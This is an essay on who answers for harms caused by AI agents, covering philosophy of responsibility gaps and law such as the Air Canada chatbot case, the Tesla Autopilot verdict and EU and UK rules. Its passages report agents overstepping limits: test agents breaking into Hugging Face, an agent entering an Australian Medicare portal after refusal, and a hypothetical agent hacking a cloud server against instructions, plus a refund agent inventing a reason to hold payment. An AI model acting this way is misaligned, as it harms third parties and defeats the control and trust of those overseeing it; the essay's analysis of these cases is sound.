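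Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. It hasn't malfunctioned, and it has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow considers whom to put on trial. The programmers may have warned the military about the risk, and in any case a system that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The officer who sent the aircraft took a risk, but if the aircraft really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it unfair to hold the officer responsible for its choice. The machine itself can't be meaningfully punished because it can't suffer.

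Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a harmful choice only if they had control over it and could foresee it.
2. Nobody had control over this choice or could foresee it.
3. The AI system can't be responsible for it either.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible.

Matthias concludes that morality and law need a new way to deal with such harms, since people won't give up the machines. But Sparrow holds that someone must be responsible for every death in a just war, so it would be wrong to use these weapons at all.

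### Did nobody have control?

The manager chose to let an AI agent handle refunds, knowing it would get some wrong, though they didn't choose to delay the heater refund. This is the best objection to the claim that nobody had control or foresight. People can control whether they use a system and foresee the kinds of harm it may do, even if they can't predict a particular error.

Matthias says that statistical knowledge of this sort, such as knowing that 97% of lifts perform close to their best, doesn't help with responsibility because it is no guarantee against errors. But responsibility rarely requires a guarantee. Someone who throws bricks off a roof without looking is responsible even though they can't predict whom they will hit. The manager took far more care than that, but the example shows that a person can be responsible for imposing a risk without foreseeing how it will turn out.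 It doesn't settle whether the risk was reasonable. Matthias allows something close to this in a footnote, where he says that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings.

Sparrow's case for excusing the officer has a similar weakness. He accepts that an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, because the officer accepted that risk. He treats autonomous weapons differently because they choose their targets, and he holds that nobody else can be responsible for what an agent does autonomously. That claim seems too strong, because a shop owner who leaves a known thief alone with the till bears some responsibility for the theft, although the thief acted freely. Sparrow could reply that the owner is responsible only for leaving the thief there, but the owner would still have to answer for that.

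Whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how it is described. It is easy to foresee that something will go wrong with a refund, but almost impossible to foresee that the agent will hold back £120 because a heater company is short of money. A fair description would have pointed to a useful precaution. The manager could have foreseen that the agent might delay a payment for some reason outside the rules, and an alert for refunds on hold would have caught that. If most retailers set such alerts and this one didn't, the auditor was wrong to find no fault, and the supposed gap in responsibility disappears. To keep the case free of fault, we can suppose that the retailer did have an alert, but set it to go off after three weeks because genuine confirmations often take that long.

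Unlike Matthias's lift, which kept changing after it was tested, the refund agent uses a model that the provider trained beforehand, so the manager can test the version that will handle real customers. Cases where nobody is at fault are therefore probably rarer with today's agents than Matthias's examples suggest. They will still occur, because no set of tests covers every note that might turn up in an order system.

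### Could the AI system be responsible?

Sparrow denies that the machine is responsible, because he thinks being responsible means being a fitting target of praise or blame, and so of reward or punishment. One could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but he doubts that any of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that people found morally compelling. A robot that could suffer like that would presumably deserve protection itself, so sending it into battle instead of a soldier would still put someone in danger.

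Responsibility may not require the ability to suffer. People hold the dead responsible for their crimes, though nobody can punish them now. If responsibility mainly requires understanding reasons and acting on them, an AI system might one day be responsible whether or not it could suffer. In a doctoral thesis, Porter defends the standard view that only humans now bear moral responsibility, but accepts that this could change. On Porter's account, the idea of a responsible AI system is neither incoherent nor physically impossible.

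However, today's agents provide little evidence of the necessary abilities. On Nyholm's account, described earlier, a responsible agent must be able to understand criticism and then defend its conduct or change it. An AI agent can apologize fluently, but that isn't good evidence that it understood what was wrong or that the reason it gave was the real one. This lack of evidence is a better reason than Sparrow's to think that current systems aren't responsible, because it doesn't require settling whether a machine can suffer.

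Even if an AI system were responsible for its choices, it wouldn't replace the people around it. The customer with the broken heater needs someone who can pay her and change the rules, and the agent can do only what the retailer lets it do. A company would have an obvious motive to call its system responsible if that excused its managers. But the system's responsibility needn't excuse them, just as an employee's guilt doesn't excuse a manager who ignored warnings about that employee.

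### Answering without fault

Suppose nobody controlled or foresaw the delay and the agent isn't responsible. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that people can still be responsible in one important sense, that of being answerable for the harm without being blameworthy.

His rule is that a person is morally answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. He calls this "strict" answerability because it doesn't require fault. In his main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver who is driving carefully runs over a child through bad luck. Drivers have an obligation to guard against accidents and this driver caused one, so he owes the child's parents an answer. He might only be able to say that he did his best and that what happened was beyond his control, but he would also have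 to acknowledge his part in the death and assure them that he took it seriously.

Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If someone can't do what they had reason to do, the reason remains, and they should do the next best thing. A parent who fails to take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver had reason to avoid hitting anyone. Now that he has hit someone, the next best thing includes facing the parents, because walking away as if the death had nothing to do with him would be a further wrong. Kiener calls this an inference to the best explanation and doesn't claim to have proved it.

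By this rule, the manager owes the customer an answer about her heater. Putting the agent in charge of refunds contributed to the delay, and protecting customers from wrongful delays was part of the manager's job. Baum and colleagues, who build their account of supervision on Kiener's work, point out that a person still has a right to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent reached its decision. The manager can say what tests the shop ran, admit that the delay was wrong, pay the £120 and explain what will change.

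Baum and colleagues also distinguish between kinds of answer a person can give. Someone who offers a justification denies that anything was wrong, for example because a hold really did protect customers. Someone who offers an excuse admits the wrong but gives a reason not to be blamed, which is the manager's position here. A person can also deny that the agent caused the harm, or say that their role never required them to guard against it. If the customer had lost money betting on how long the refund would take, the manager could fairly give this last answer.

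The philosopher David Shoemaker would reject this idea. On his view, people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment. The test is whether it would make sense for them afterwards to change how they make decisions, to prevent something similar. The lorry driver drove well and has nothing to change, so he isn't answerable for the death. According to Baum and colleagues, Shoemaker also argues that a person can answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity in that situation to respond to the reasons against it. Nobody has that opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable.

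Kiener agrees that answerability requires an opportunity, but he distinguishes the chance to avoid a harm at the moment of action from the earlier chance to take precautions. The driver had no chance to react when the child appeared, but he had earlier chances to check his brakes, get enough sleep and keep to the speed limit. Drivers take these precautions because of the reasons against hitting a child, so the precautions are a response to those reasons. Similarly, the manager couldn't have spotted that the status on the heater order was unusual, but had months to test the agent, set alerts and restrict what it could do.

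The distinction answers Shoemaker's point about opportunity, but I doubt it settles the dispute.

Shoemaker could still say that the driver answers for his precautions and, if they were good, for nothing more. Kiener's argument that he has more to answer for rests mainly on how callous it would be to tell the parents otherwise. That is persuasive for a driver who meets the family, but less so for a provider's engineer who will never hear of the customer. The reply is also weaker for stranger harms, because an earlier chance to prepare means little if no precaution would have affected the harm.

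In practice, the two views may differ less over AI systems than over the lorry. After the heater delay, the obvious change for the manager to make is to forbid holds based on a supplier's finances. If revising the rules this way makes sense, the manager might be answerable by Shoemaker's own test, although Shoemaker could reply that learning something new is different from correcting a bad judgment.

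Strict answerability doesn't identify anyone to blame. Kiener suggests that once people reliably answer for harm, blame may be unnecessary unless their answers reveal a fault. That seems right for the heater, since the customer wants her money and an honest explanation far more than a culprit. Sparrow's surrendering soldiers are a harder case. He says that grieving relatives are entitled to an answer about why the soldiers died, which strict answerability would give them. But he also wants it to be possible to prosecute war crimes, and a faultless officer's explanation doesn't make that possible. The handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, however, argues that a responsibility gap need not arise, and is not necessarily troubling if it does.

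### Divided or full responsibility

The manager, the employee and the provider all contributed to the heater delay, and Kiener's rule could make all of them answerable. Philosophers disagree about whether they also divide the responsibility. Sara Bernstein holds that a person's responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to their causal contribution, which is the idea behind the Shapley shares calculated earlier. Michael Zimmerman objects that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". One person can be fully responsible without being the only one responsible, and a second wrongdoer doesn't excuse the first.

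Kiener mostly agrees with Zimmerman. He imagines two assassins whose bullets kill a victim only in combination. Each assassin partly causes the death, but neither causes a part of it, because a death has no parts. Both are therefore responsible for the whole death. Kiener allows that their degree of responsibility may depend on their contribution, but finds it hard to say how. Suppose two other assassins fire at once, and either bullet alone would have killed. Each of them contributes more than each of the first pair if causing something means transferring energy to it, but less if it means making a difference to what happens, because the victim would have died anyway. Making responsibility proportionate to contribution therefore requires first choosing how to measure contribution.

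On Kiener's account, a person either owes an answer or doesn't, although a larger contribution can make the obligation stronger and give others a reason to ask that person first. Baum and colleagues likewise hold that a supervisor and a provider can each be fully answerable for the same harm. But people who contributed nothing don't owe an answer. If a second employee at the shop would also have accepted the hold on the heater refund but never saw the file, that employee was only a backup and doesn't have to answer for the delay.

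Holding each person fully responsible explains blame well. If two reviewers both approve a £5,000 refund unread, neither is less careless because the other was careless too. A manager who halved each reprimand would be treating them more leniently just because someone else was also at fault. Blame can still differ between them because of their conduct, for instance if one had an hour to read the file and the other had a minute.

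Compensation has to work differently. The shop owes the customer £120 in total, not £360, even though three parties are each fully answerable. Somebody must divide the bill, and contribution or fault is a reasonable basis for the shares. Baum and colleagues leave compensation open for this reason. Their account identifies parties who owe an explanation, and the law has to decide who pays.

The two views also have different problems when many people contribute. If a hundred people across the provider and the retailer contributed equally, the proportional view gives each of them 1% of the responsibility, which is easy to ignore. Full answerability prevents this dilution in theory, but it creates a practical problem that Kiener calls responsibility abundance. A customer can't question a hundred people about one heater, and picking a few of them seems arbitrary and unjust, so she may get no answer.

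One solution is for somebody to volunteer to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility for whatever autonomous robots do. The usual objection is that people can't become responsible just by saying they are. Kiener thinks his account helps here, because a volunteer who contributed to the harm was already answerable, and stepping forward makes it fair for others to question them. At the retailer, the volunteer could be the named owner of the refund process. The owner's apology shouldn't end the matter, though, because only the provider may be able to explain why the agent invented a reason to wait.

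### When a supervisor signs the agent's judgment

A person who signs for a decision may still be unable to explain it. Suppose the agent drafts a letter refusing the heater refund because the damage "is consistent with misuse", and the employee signs it. When the customer phones to ask how she is supposed to have misused the heater, the employee doesn't know.

Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, uses the term "unowned judgment" for an evaluation, claim or decision that is shaped by AI and enters important work, but that no person or institution can stand behind and answer for. Sparrow raised a similar worry in 2007 with the example of a fighter pilot whose display marks aircraft as friend or foe using an AI system's interpretation of the radar. The pilot makes the final decision to fire, but it depends almost entirely on a decision the system has already made.

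Ye's main example is academic peer review. The machine-learning conference ICML had two sets of rules for reviewers in 2026. One prohibited language models, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing prose but limited their use in critical assessment. The organisers used hidden prompts to look for violations of the ban, and rejected hundreds of submissions in connection with reviews that seemed to break it. Ye objects that detecting AI use doesn't establish whether the reviewer could defend the review. Reviewers still own the judgment if they wrote the assessment themselves and had a model tidy the grammar, or if they took a criticism from a model, checked it against the paper and agreed with it. The judgment is unowned if the reviewer submits an objection they can't explain.

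The reviewer agreed to assess the paper and could have declined to submit an objection they didn't understand. They had both control and knowledge, so this isn't a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. The refund employee may have a better excuse if the retailer gave them too little time to check the case.

Ye proposes "judgment ownership checkpoints", which are decisions that an institution marks in advance as needing a human owner. The owner must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to a challenge and take responsibility for correcting mistakes. For a conference, these decisions might include whether a paper is new and whether to accept it. The retailer could require an owner for every refusal above £100 but not for routine approvals.

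The second example, from journalism, shows why a simple disclosure rule may fail. Ye cites interviews by Xiao and colleagues in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists often used AI to draft, summarise and translate but were reluctant to tell coworkers, who might think them lazy or careless. These journalists may stand behind their articles and still hide how they wrote them. If people get less credit when they admit to using AI, an employer will learn less about which judgments its staff have handed over to AI.

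Ye's paper is a short position paper, and its two cases don't show how common unowned judgments are. Its proposed test is also easier to pass than it looks, because someone who can't defend a judgment can ask the AI system for a defence and repeat it. A manager could make the test harder by choosing a few signed refusals each week and asking the employee which evidence supports each one, with only the customer's file open.

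### The intrusions into Hugging Face and Medicare

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into other organisations' systems, apparently without any person telling them to. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident and coverage in Fortune, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, which investigated, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them from one another.

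OpenAI gave its fullest public answer on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began, when it published its report alongside others by METR and Redwood Research. Axios reported that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation.

OpenAI set up the test and was responsible for containing it, and an attack on a real target is one of the most foreseeable things that can go wrong in a hacking test. The attack is therefore not a clear example of a responsibility gap, even though no person chose it. On Kiener's account, the company owed Hugging Face an answer whether or not it had been careless. Whether it also deserves blame depends on how good its precautions were, which an outside investigation can help establish.

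The Australian case began earlier but came to light later. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that in mid-June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines. After it was refused certain data, it entered an old portal run by Services Australia, the government's social services agency. It copied unpublished statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance system, along with internal files. The government believes the agent didn't access any personal data.

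OpenAI noticed the intrusion on 11 August, while reviewing the activity of models in training. It told the government on 10 September, about 12 weeks after the intrusion, by emailing a general address for reporting security flaws. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister about a week before that email. If Altman knew about the intrusion by then, he missed an obvious opportunity to mention it.

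Some of the remaining delay happened on the government's side. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which relays the BBC's reporting, says the email took several days to reach the national cyber security centre, and that a minister and then the prime minister heard about it later still. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays in Canberra, based on officials' emails and texts. Services Australia had its own duty to protect the files on its old portal, so under Kiener's rule it may owe the public an answer too, though that doesn't reduce what OpenAI owes.

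OpenAI answered first to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. He told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern", and Altman admitted to problems with the company's protocols. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. According to Infobae, he apologised, said that the intrusion should not have happened and accepted that the company should have handled it better. In Baum and colleagues' terms, Kwon acknowledged fault rather than offering an excuse.

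The gap argument might apply to the agent's decision to enter the portal, since nobody at OpenAI made it. But it can't apply to the 30-day delay in reporting the intrusion, because people at the company knew about the intrusion, could have reported it sooner and chose when and how to do so. Much of the Australian government's criticism concerned this delay, which it called inadequate disclosure.

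OpenAI has faced few direct consequences in Australia. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law and that the company isn't expected to face any penalty. The federal police said they hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, which doesn't show that no law applied. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, including mandatory reporting of such incidents, a new regulator and work on a possible offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. According to Știrile ProTV, the offence would apply to a company that hadn't taken reasonable measures beforehand. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded".

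The Medicare case also shows a practical weakness in answerability. Kiener describes people who must explain themselves when those they have harmed ask them to, but Australia couldn't ask about an intrusion it hadn't noticed. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out that companies could still decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. When victims can't see the harm, the duty to answer has to include a duty to tell them about it first. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that this allowed it to notify New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours.

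## How law and professional rules assign liability

When a wronged customer has lost money, courts decide who pays, mostly by using rules that are much older than AI agents. Lawmakers have recently added some rules that depend directly on who was supervising the system.

### Three routes to compensation

The most general basis for liability is fault, which common-law countries handle mainly through the tort of negligence. A claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant was careless, and that the carelessness caused a reasonably foreseeable kind of loss.

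Suppose the retailer tries to recover a wrongful refund from an employee who approved it without reading the order record. Employees owe their employer reasonable care, and the employee was careless if there was time to open the record. Causation is harder to establish, because the retailer has to prove that a proper check would more likely than not have stopped the payment. It probably would have if reviewers who read the record catch 60% of the agent's errors, but probably not if they catch only 40%, in which case the law would not treat the employee's carelessness as a cause of the loss. A court would also want evidence about this particular refund, since some errors are much easier to spot than others. If the retailer allowed 28.8 seconds for each case, the employee could also reply that no reasonable reviewer would have done better.

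The retailer can also be vicariously liable for people who act on its behalf. If the employee carelessly sends a customer's bank details to a stranger, the customer may be able to sue the retailer. But as the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded, vicarious liability doesn't extend to the AI agent, because it isn't a legal person. The law of agency, under which one person can make binding deals for another, raises the same problem. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from a working group of Singaporean lawyers convened by the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, considers agency law briefly and then turns to contract and negligence. A business is therefore liable for what its AI agent does only if the business has broken a duty of its own.

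Product liability applies to whoever made or supplied a defective product, and a manufacturer can be liable without having been careless. It is a poor fit for the wrongful refund because these laws generally cover injury and property damage, and the retailer has only lost money. If a fault in the provider's model caused the refund, the retailer has to rely on its contract with the provider, which may limit what it can recover.

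If the agent refuses a customer's valid refund claim, she seldom needs any of these routes against the shop, because her contract and consumer law already entitle her to the refund. These routes matter more if she has lost something beyond the refund or wants to sue the provider, with which she has no contract.

### The Air Canada chatbot

The best-known case about a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of buying the ticket. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the reduction.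 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's summary of an argument that the airline didn't explain, though retellings such as The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* attribute it to the airline. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

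The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right policy elsewhere on the site. Accepting this argument would have made customers responsible for checking the chatbot's work. Rivers saw no reason for them to have to compare one part of a website with another.

Moffatt v. Air Canada is a weak precedent because it comes from a small-claims tribunal, Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. In a message to other academic lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the tribunal's analysis rather superficial.

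The decision also leaves open how careful a business has to be. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Rivers had to find both that the chatbot's answer was wrong and that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline didn't tell him what kind of chatbot it was, and the decision mentions no evidence of testing. A retailer that had tested its refund agent on thousands of old requests would have a better defence to a claim of this kind, but it still couldn't defend itself by blaming the agent.

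### Who is driving

Driving is the clearest example of how liability depends on who is supervising, because the law has long attached duties to whoever is driving. A person using a driver-assistance system must supervise it throughout and remains the driver, even when the system steers and brakes. A self-driving system needs no human monitoring while it operates.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Model S went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%.

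Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the jury ordered Tesla to pay $19.5 million in compensatory damages to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. These amounts make up Tesla's 33% share, so the jury must have valued the whole loss at about $129 million. McGee had already settled with the claimants. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which are meant to punish and deter.

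McGee's failure to watch the road didn't clear Tesla, because much of the case against the company concerned how it had arranged for drivers to supervise Autopilot. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the claimants argued that Tesla let drivers use the system on roads it wasn't designed for, did too little to make sure they paid attention, and chose a name that gave a misleading impression of what the system could do.

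The effect of the percentages depends on who is suing. Marquette University Law School points out that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing from Tesla for his own injuries. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, so McGee's carelessness didn't bar them from recovering damages. In an earlier trial over a fatal crash in which the driver had been drinking, the jury found that Tesla bore no blame, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

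*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, defends Tesla. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and the brief argues that no car in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Florida law judges a design by the technical knowledge available when the company made the product. Automatic braking for hazards outside the lane, one of the features the claimants wanted, might also have made cars brake for hazards that weren't there.

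These groups have an obvious interest in limiting manufacturers' liability, but their point about braking is fair. Their argument from industry custom is less persuasive when applied to where drivers could use Autopilot. If a company introduces an unusual feature, the fact that other cars lack similar restrictions is weak evidence that its own car didn't need them.

The verdict isn't final, because Tesla appealed after Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026. In September, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported the claimants' answer that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee had been misled about Autopilot's safety. On 9 November, Tesla was still urging the appeal court to set the verdict aside, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*. The news site Electrek reports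 that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems failed in committee in March, but its sponsor could introduce it again.

### The British user-in-charge

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the "user-in-charge" of a vehicle that the government has authorised to drive itself generally commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives. The user-in-charge is someone who, while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, is in the vehicle and in a position to control it but isn't doing so. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which the law firm SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* describes as responsible for how the vehicle drives.

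The immunity continues for a while after the person takes over. If the system steers into the wrong lane and the user-in-charge then takes the wheel, they commit no offence as a result of what the vehicle did, unless their own driving afterwards falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

The immunity covers how the vehicle is driven but not the driver's condition or qualifications, so it doesn't protect someone who is drunk or has no licence. If the vehicle issues a "transition demand", which calls on the person to take control, the immunity normally ends when the time allowed for this runs out. It also excludes people who deliberately tamper with the vehicle so that it drives itself where it isn't authorised to.

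A criminal defendant who relies on the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time, and usually that the time for taking over hadn't run out. Vehicle records will therefore be important evidence. According to Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), insurers' investigations will likewise depend on whether the system or the person was in control.

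The immunity covers only criminal liability. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* explains that an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, gives insurers the role of compensating victims of accidents involving automated vehicles. An insurer that has paid can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

McGee would have had no immunity under this scheme. Autopilot only assists the driver, and according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce he was steering and accelerating, so he was also controlling the car.

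Nobody in Britain can yet be a user-in-charge, because the authorisation scheme isn't running. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation. Parliament must first approve a statement of what counts as safe driving, which is still a draft according to the trade association techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*.

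The Act's marketing rules will apply sooner. From 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), companies marketing to users in the UK may call a vehicle "self-driving", "autonomous" or "driverless" only if the government has listed or authorised it as able to drive itself. "Autopilot" isn't a protected term, but a product name could contribute to a broader offence under the Act, which is misleading people into thinking that an unauthorised vehicle can safely and legally drive itself.

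### European rules on oversight and defects

The EU's AI Act imposes supervision duties that apply whether or not anyone suffers a loss. Under Article 14, the provider of a "high-risk" AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, reject or reverse a result, and stop the system.

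Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also use the system according to the provider's instructions, monitor how it works, and keep its logs for at least six months if they are under the deployer's control.

If these articles applied to the refund desk, a provider that supplied a review screen without the purchase date might breach Article 14, and a retailer that gave a good screen to an untrained employee would breach Article 26. The articles' requirements roughly match the power and knowledge that Sterz and colleagues think a supervisor needs, but they don't specify how many cases one person may review. A regulator or court would have to decide whether 28.8 seconds a case amounts to "necessary support".

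The refund agent probably isn't high-risk. The Act's list includes AI systems for hiring, assessing creditworthiness and deciding who receives public benefits, but not for ordinary refunds. The list also includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers, so if the retailer used AI to score its reviewers, that system could be subject to stricter rules than the agent whose work they review.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for most of the listed uses on 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI systems that form part of products already subject to EU safety rules. Once the duties apply, a provider or deployer that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3%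 of its worldwide turnover (whichever is higher, for a large company), but the fine doesn't compensate anyone who was harmed.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive sets rules for compensating people harmed by defective products. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while older products remain under the previous rules. The revised directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness.

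An ordinary claimant may be unable to find the defect in an AI system, so a court can order the company to disclose evidence when the claim is plausible. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the company can try to rebut that presumption. The same presumption applies if the product didn't meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A provider that didn't comply with Article 14 might therefore make a later claim against it easier to prove.

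The directive covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it wouldn't apply to a wrongful refund even if the shop were in Dublin. But if a defect in an AI agent that controls a customer's heating caused her pipes to freeze, she could claim for the damage to her home.

Suppose an employee assigned to watch the heating agent had ignored an alarm. Under the directive, a third party's carelessness doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, so the manufacturer must compensate the victim in full. It can then seek a contribution from the employee or their employer if national law allows it. In the Florida case, McGee's 67% share of the fault reduced the compensation Tesla had to pay by the same percentage. If a careless supervisor can't pay their share, the victim bears the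 loss in Florida, while the manufacturer bears it in the EU.

### An agent that breaks in to book a class

IMDA's working group of more than 20 members, which met between March and May 2026, tested fault and strict liability on an invented case. Alice uses a personal assistant agent from company Y. Y's terms warn that the agent may act unexpectedly and that users are responsible for what it does. Alice gives the agent access to a document, stored with cloud company Z, that contains her phone number and card details. She tells the agent to ask before it takes any sensitive or high-impact step.

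Alice instructs her AI agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The agent can't open a document stored with Z because Z's service is down for maintenance, so it hacks into Z's servers. This prolongs the downtime and makes other people's files public, and some of those people lose money to identity thieves. In its written reasoning, the agent recognised that this was a high-impact action and noted that Alice was asleep and the class might soon be full.

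The working group distinguished three things a defendant might foresee: that some harm will occur, what type it will be, and how it will come about. In negligence, the type of harm usually has to be foreseeable, but the way it happens doesn't. A firm that deploys a trading agent can foresee financial losses. If the agent causes them by stealing from other users' accounts, the firm can't escape liability by saying it expected only bad trades.

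By this reasoning, the refund agent's odd reason for delaying the heater refund would do little to protect the retailer, because late payment is an ordinary harm for such an agent to cause.

The class booking is harder because the harm is far out of proportion to the task. A company that sells an agent to book restaurants doesn't obviously expect it to expose strangers' files. Some members replied that everyone now knows agents behave unexpectedly, so those who build and use them have accepted that risk. But IMDA's paper also recognises that the legal test requires a type of harm to be foreseeable, and that foreseeing "something unexpected" doesn't identify one.

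The position may already have changed, because the paper came out in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A company selling a similar agent today would find it harder to argue that a break-in was an unforeseeable kind of harm, at least if its agent had the skill and access to carry one out.

Besides foreseeability, Z and the people whose files leaked would have to show that Y owed them a duty of care, although Y had no dealings with them. The group worried that such a duty might be owed to the whole world. The claimants would also have to work out whether the failure came from the model's training, Y's safeguards or Alice's instructions. The agent's written reasoning suggests that better instructions wouldn't have helped, since the agent ignored the ones it had, but such reasoning isn't always an accurate account of why a model acted.

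If Alice, Y and the model's developer all took reasonable care, nobody would be liable in negligence. One solution is strict liability, perhaps with one company paying the victims first and then recovering shares from the others. Some members of the paper's working group liked this because victims wouldn't have to trace the fault. Others objected that it would expose companies to open-ended claims and treat those that tested their agents the same as those that didn't. A cap on damages, or a rule limited to high-risk uses, would partly address the concern about open-ended claims. The paper doesn't recommend a policy. The group included people from Google, Meta and OpenAI, which have a stake in the answer, although the paper says its views aren't their employers' positions.

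In California, a law known as AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the position that Rivers attributed to Air Canada. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that other people were at fault. In a Californian court, Y couldn't argue that the agent had acted on its own, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in. AB 316 therefore wouldn't determine who pays for the class booking.

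### What a signature certifies

Some rules make it easier to identify who is responsible by requiring a person to sign for the work. Thousands of programmers submit changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and each adds a "Signed-off-by" line with their name. The project's guidance on AI coding assistants bars AI agents from adding this line, because only a human can legally certify what it stands for. A person who submits AI-assisted code must review all of it, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution. The guidance also asks them to name the AI tool in an "Assisted-by" line.

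The sign-off certifies much less than the guidance requires. It refers to the Developer Certificate of Origin, which covers where the code came from and whether the contributor has the right to submit it, but not whether the contributor has tested or understood it. The project has a separate "Reviewed-by" line for someone who has done a technical review, reported any problems to the author and concluded that the change is worth including. Even that reviewer doesn't guarantee that the code will work.

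This separation would help at the refund desk, where one "approve" button could mean "I checked the evidence" or only "I have authority to release this payment". With separate statements, an investigator would at least know which one the employee had made.

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of their knowledge after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances. The rule doesn't mention AI, but the lawyer has the same duty whether a junior colleague or a chatbot wrote the draft.

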